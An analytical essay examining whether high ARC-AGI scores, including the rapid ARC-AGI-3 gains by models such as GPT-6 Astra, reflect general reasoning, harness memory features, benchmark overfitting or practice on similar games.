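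None of these networks can read a sentence or attempt an AIME question. Yet on ARC-AGI-1, TRM scores less than 10 points below the 53 percent that OpenAI's released o3 reached at its medium setting, and Vision ARC scores higher than o3 did. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a solver with no neural network scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It searches for short programs, guided by pattern-matchers for basic ideas about shapes and objects, and needs about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

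An ARC score in this range therefore doesn't prove general reasoning, because small networks without that ability can match it. Their results don't show that o3 solved its tasks in the same narrow way, since different methods can produce the same score. Showing that a model is a general reasoner requires evidence from other kinds of problem.

Vakde would defend the small networks using Chollet's own definition of intelligence as efficient learning, since they learn from about a thousand puzzles and very little else. This defense has some merit, because a language model that has read much of the internet starts with far more knowledge, which makes an equal score less impressive by that measure. But TRM goes through its training set 100,000 times, which is inefficient in another sense, and Chollet's definition also counts the range of tasks a system can learn. TRM's score drops from 44.6 to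 7.8 percent when the tasks get harder but keep the same format. The 76-million-parameter model, also a small network, does much better than that, so the drop reflects the limits of TRM's design and training more than those of small networks in general.

### The colour code that nobody mentioned

Hidden tests offer less protection against overfitting when they closely resemble public data, and Chollet and colleagues believe this is now a problem for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model that has trained heavily on the public tasks is well prepared for the hidden ones, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. They can't tell whether developers intend it.

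Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still described a target as green (3) and a pattern as magenta (6), the colours those digits have in ARC.

The match is good evidence that the model had learned about ARC, which it recognised from the layout of the digits. The colours are unlikely to match by luck, and they can't have come from the best-known alternative, the standard colour code for computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

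This observation is much weaker evidence about the score. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, along with many discussions and solutions, so a model could learn the colours from web text without any targeted training on the puzzles. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help find a puzzle's rule. The observation doesn't suggest that the hidden tasks leaked, because the public ones use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much the effect adds to scores.

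The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* goes further and states that AI companies are tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. This is plainly true of competition entries, which are openly tuned to the benchmark. To test whether it is true of commercial models, outsiders would need to compare the models' ARC scores with their scores on new tasks that require the same ideas but look different. If people find the two sets equally hard, much higher scores on ARC would show that familiarity with the benchmark raises scores substantially.

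### Does practice on some ARC tasks help with others?

Schwoebel and colleagues found little evidence for the overfitting argument's assumption that practice on public tasks carries over to hidden ones. They trained their Qwen model on up to 200 ARC tasks and tested it on others, without any test-time training. Accuracy rose from 3 to 5 percent. They had expected a weak result because each task has a new rule, so the tasks have little in common that a model could learn.

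Larger experiments suggest the opposite. ARC scores rose sharply when Liu, Wu and colleagues added ARC tasks to their training mix, and when the Enigmata model's reinforcement learning included such tasks. Even NVARC's model, after all its earlier training, gained almost 3 points when Nguyen and Trinh trained it on real tasks.

Compared with these results, a 2-point rise in a small model after 200 tasks is mainly evidence that 200 tasks are too few or that this model was too weak to learn from them. Practice on ARC does help models with unfamiliar ARC rules, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. A model may learn to follow a column through rows of digits, write a grid of the right size, and try common ideas such as symmetry or gravity before rare ones. These skills are useful on every ARC task but on few other tasks.

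The same paper has a more encouraging result on List Functions, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule for changing one list of numbers into another. After training on 128 of these rules, a model solved 40 percent of problems based on 60 rules it had not seen. A copy trained on wrong answers solved 6 percent. That gap is larger than the benefit of training if the wrong answers made the copy worse than an untrained model. Still, the result suggests that training can improve a model's ability to infer new rules from examples when the rules are similar enough. Schwoebel and colleagues found no transfer when they trained models on a mixture of unrelated simulated worlds.

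### Does practice on ARC help with anything else?

Very few experiments directly test whether training on generated ARC puzzles improves reasoning elsewhere. In the closest one, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, adding ARC tasks to the training mix sharply lowered the average mathematics score. The ARC tasks reduced the share of AIME problems in the mix, but so did the 953 puzzle types, and adding those had raised the average. Each mix was trained on only once, so the run with ARC tasks may simply have gone badly.

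*Enigmata* also shows no sign of a benefit, since its model's AIME score fell slightly while its ARC score rose. Papers on the other puzzle suites that include ARC tasks report no run that removes only those tasks.

A network that can only output grids can't be tested on mathematics, so the question of transfer hardly applies to the specialised systems. Their designs do work on other problems. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* uses the same architecture on another benchmark, PPBench, and Case and Danger adapted their program search to recover differential equations from noisy measurements. But in such cases the researchers apply the method to new data without reusing anything the system learned from ARC.

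A proper test would train three copies of one general reasoning model by reinforcement learning with equal computation, one on ARC tasks, one on ordinary logic puzzles and one on mathematics. List Functions would be a sensible first benchmark for comparing them because, like ARC, it requires inferring a rule from a few examples, but it has no grids or colours. If training on ARC didn't improve results there, an improvement in competition mathematics would be surprising.

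## What the ARC-AGI-3 results show

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver infers a rule from a few solved examples. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the solver plays a small video game. It gets no instructions and has to learn by trial and error what the buttons do and how to win. The leading models scored below 1 percent at first, but eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

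Some of this steep rise came from changes to the software around the models, which involved no training, so not all of it is evidence that models have learned to reason about unfamiliar problems.

### Games without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. The available actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. As in the older versions, players need only core knowledge. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

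*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how the designers tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also had a program press buttons at random, and accepted a level only if this would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for opening levels. Ten members of the public then tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it.

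ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games means that each game was solved by some people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48 percent on the public games.

ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, and uses the other 55 in its competition. The designers made the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, to guard against the overfitting they suspect in earlier versions of the benchmark.

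### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number taken by the middle performer among the people who completed the level. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the result.

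Suppose people need 10 actions for a level. A model that also needs 10 scores 100 percent, one that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 would score 1 percent. But ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions to save money, so any model that finishes a level scores at least about 4 percent on it.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. At half that pace it scores 10 percent. A further cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failure on hard ones.

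A score of 0.4 percent is roughly what a model would get by completing only the first level of three of the 55 games, which is close to no ability at all. A model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 percent. A better memory could easily halve its actions by keeping it from repeating experiments, which would raise its score to 100 percent even though it solved no new levels.

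### From under 1 percent to 100

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, called Standard and Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, retains and can do during a test, and these two differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
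| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. Their higher scores come from the results table on ARC Prize's site, which lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Faisal attributes the higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the Provider Adapter. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter too, since the model's Standard score is 16 points lower.

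Tufa Labs won the open competition with 72.56 percent on the private games, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different sets of games and competitors build their systems for this benchmark. Still, it suggests that a purpose-built system can score about as high as a leading general model that has to play with a poor memory.

Each official score comes from a single run, according to ARC Prize's testing policy. With 55 games, a score's standard error is at most 6.7 points. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness could therefore be luck. The OpenAI and Google models' scores differ by 30 to 48 points between the two harnesses, which is too much for chance to plausibly explain.

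### What a model remembers between moves

Reasoning models write private reasoning before they give a visible reply. Under the Standard harness, only the visible reply carries over to the next turn, and the model's instructions state this. The model can include notes for later turns in its reply, but it loses the private reasoning behind them.

The harness also limited how much of a game's history a model could see. According to OpenAI, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 complete grids. Some levels take a person about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

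The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. It keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Neither feature contains advice about games.

OpenAI tested both features on GPT-5.6 Sol before ARC Prize adopted the adapter. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its models had also beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire* in other set-ups, so it is plausible that the official set-up had a serious problem. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair.

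By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how the two respond to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
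| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

More thinking raised the score by 24 points under the Standard harness but made no visible difference with the adapter. More thinking also made the runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves. A plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, and more thinking helps it do so.

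GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, as the news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This complicates that reading, because at that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps the longer record of the game accounts for most of the high score, or the model reasoned in its visible replies. Testing one memory feature at a time would show which.

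People keep their memories between moves, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison between a model and a person. The Standard harness is more uniform across developers, but its scores also depend on how well a model writes notes for itself, since it forgets everything else between moves.

### One model, four scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show most clearly how much the set-up matters, because the model has played the same 25 public games in at least four set-ups.

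| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games (%) |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.4 |
| Rodionov's verification agent | about 99 |

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The figure of roughly 99% is somewhat generous, because the researchers took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting, and kept the better score. Even so, the model's weights were the same in all of these rows.

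Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of such a design help. All four of his agents could write and run code. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to turn its description into a working program, and the third also received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth, the verification agent, also had to check that its program reproduced every observation exactly. Rodionov ran each agent with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two effort levels, once on each public game.

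The verification agent performed best in every setting, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring an agent to maintain a program without the checks didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, that agent did worse than the one that kept only a written description. A stronger model or a higher effort setting improved every agent, often by more than the difference between agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol then completed every public level with the verification agent. At maximum effort, it also completed them with the plain written description, using 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that the model came out after the games, so it may have seen them in training, and that he did not test it on hidden games. But contamination alone can't explain the table above, because the same weights scored 13.3 percent in the official harness, where a model could still have used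 memorised winning moves.

A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers developed using three public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. High public scores from a custom harness may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model plays new games, which is why ARC Prize keeps them off its official leaderboard.

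### How much of the rise belongs to the models

After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the two test setups differed in memory as well as model. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake.

At maximum effort, the full difference is 90.8 points. Under the Standard harness, the newer model scored 54.9 points higher, a gain that can be credited to the model if ARC Prize left the harness unchanged between July and September. The adapter adds the other 35.9 points. But this split depends on which change is counted first. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points from similar memory features on the public games. If it gained about as much on the hidden games, counting the memory first would credit about 25 points to the memory and about 66 to the newer model.

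Training and harness are also hard to separate because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and uses the same features in its products. A model's score in the adapter may depend on that training. If a developer trained a model on logic puzzles with one kind of memory and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with another, it might score poorly because the puzzles taught it nothing useful, or because the change in memory kept it from using what it had learned.

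GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than its predecessor under the same harness, so that gain has to come from the model rather than the harness. Rodionov's results with weaker models support the same conclusion. But it is hard to say which part of GPT-6 Astra's training made it so much better at these games.

### Did the models simply learn to take better notes?

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. It invented its own shorthand for the state of the game and used that shorthand to plan its moves. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

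The spring models were less orderly. ARC Prize wrote out the right strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). According to Rodionov's summary, the models often noticed what one action did but failed to fit it into a correct general rule. They also mistook a game for a familiar one, or got through an early level without learning anything that worked on the next. Some of this looks like forgetting, and these models presumably played in the harness that discarded their reasoning after each move.

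Shorthand is especially useful when a model keeps only its notes, so better note-taking probably explains part of GPT-6 Astra's lead under the Standard harness. If it explained most of the lead, letting the older GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning should have nearly closed the gap. But even then, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 percent on the hidden ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, but ARC Prize treats scores on them as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other, and this gap is about 60 points.

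GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99 percent when a harness required it to keep and test a model of each game. GPT-6 Astra seems to do something similar without a harness that requires it. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted this kind of change because good ideas from outside harnesses tend to get built into the AI models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning did. But a developer could teach a model this habit by training it on almost anything that rewards the habit, including other games.

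### General training or practice on games?

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, programming and long computer-use tasks. Debugging a program resembles playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, since the programmer changes something, watches what happens and revises a theory. If that training taught models to investigate unfamiliar systems, the ARC-AGI-3 results would be evidence of much broader transfer than any puzzle study has found.

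The breadth of recent progress fits this account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and top results in software engineering and computer use. Such broad improvement may mean that the model learned something general, or that OpenAI trained it on many things. The company credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is not specific enough to show which explanation is right.

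Skill with ARC's static grids, at least, was not enough. The table uses the results of ARC Prize for two models from July.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |

GPT-5.6 was slightly better at inferring rules from examples but much worse at the games. Its lost reasoning explains some of its weaker performance on the games, but even with memory restored, it scored far lower on them than on the grids.

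Practice on similar games would be a simpler explanation for the rise. A game with a win condition has a built-in verifier, so it suits RLVR as well as Sudoku does. ARC Prize's engine is written in Python and runs at more than 1,000 frames a second. A developer could build a comparable one, have a model write thousands of games for it, and reward wins that take few moves. The designers warn against this and want the official leaderboard to discount gains from it, but they can only do so "to the extent possible", since they can't inspect a developer's training data.

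Such practice helps less because the hidden games have different mechanics, but it still helps. A model could learn to test each key once, look for a counter that runs down, and treat the first level as a tutorial. That would count as transfer to new types within one family on the scale of distances used for puzzle training.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence that Claude Opus 5 was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that the model improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern typical of a model trained on the genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

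Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, answered that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. He is right that two games are weak evidence. The smaller overall gain on Witness is harder to dismiss, but it is only one comparison, involving a model that scored 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A similar test of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be more informative now.

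### Could the public games have given the hidden ones away?

The public games have been online since March, along with recordings of people playing them. A model that had memorised the recordings could win these games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves, but would be useless on the hidden games. Exposure may have taught models the format and the usual controls, but that knowledge is far from enough to score near 100 on games with other mechanics.

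A much higher score on the public games would normally be a warning sign that a model had been exposed to them. The gap is hard to interpret here because ARC Prize has published opposite accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, but in its later testing policy ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones. That gap is expected without any exposure if the paper's account is right, but hints at exposure if the policy's is.

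The semi-private games could also have leaked during testing. The developers agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that a little may leak over time. Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent on the private games, which don't carry this risk, so scores in that range are possible without a leak.

Exposure to the public games is the weakest of these explanations. Better memory certainly raised the scores, but a large difference between the models remained. Either general training or practice on similar games could have produced that difference, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish between the two.

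### A test that could separate them

A developer could test whether practice on similar games was the main cause of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores by taking a model from before the rise and training three copies with equal computation. The first would train on mathematics, code and computer tasks, with every game removed. The second would train on ordinary logic puzzles, and the third on generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. If the first copy improved as much as the third, practice could not be the main cause. The second copy's results would show for the first time whether puzzles like Sudoku help a model explore a world whose rules it doesn't know.

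Every copy, including one with no further training, would have to play the same hidden games under both harnesses. The developer should report how many levels each copy completes as well as its official score, because the scoring formula turns a modest reduction in moves into a large gain in score. A second set of games by other designers, such as Witness, would show whether an improvement extends beyond ARC Prize's style. Each copy would also need several runs, because there are so few games.

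University researchers would have trouble running this experiment. ARC Prize lists scores of 2.8 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.8 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the much smaller models in most puzzle studies would probably score close to zero whatever they had trained on. A harness like Rodionov's might raise their scores enough to reveal differences, as long as every copy used the same harness.
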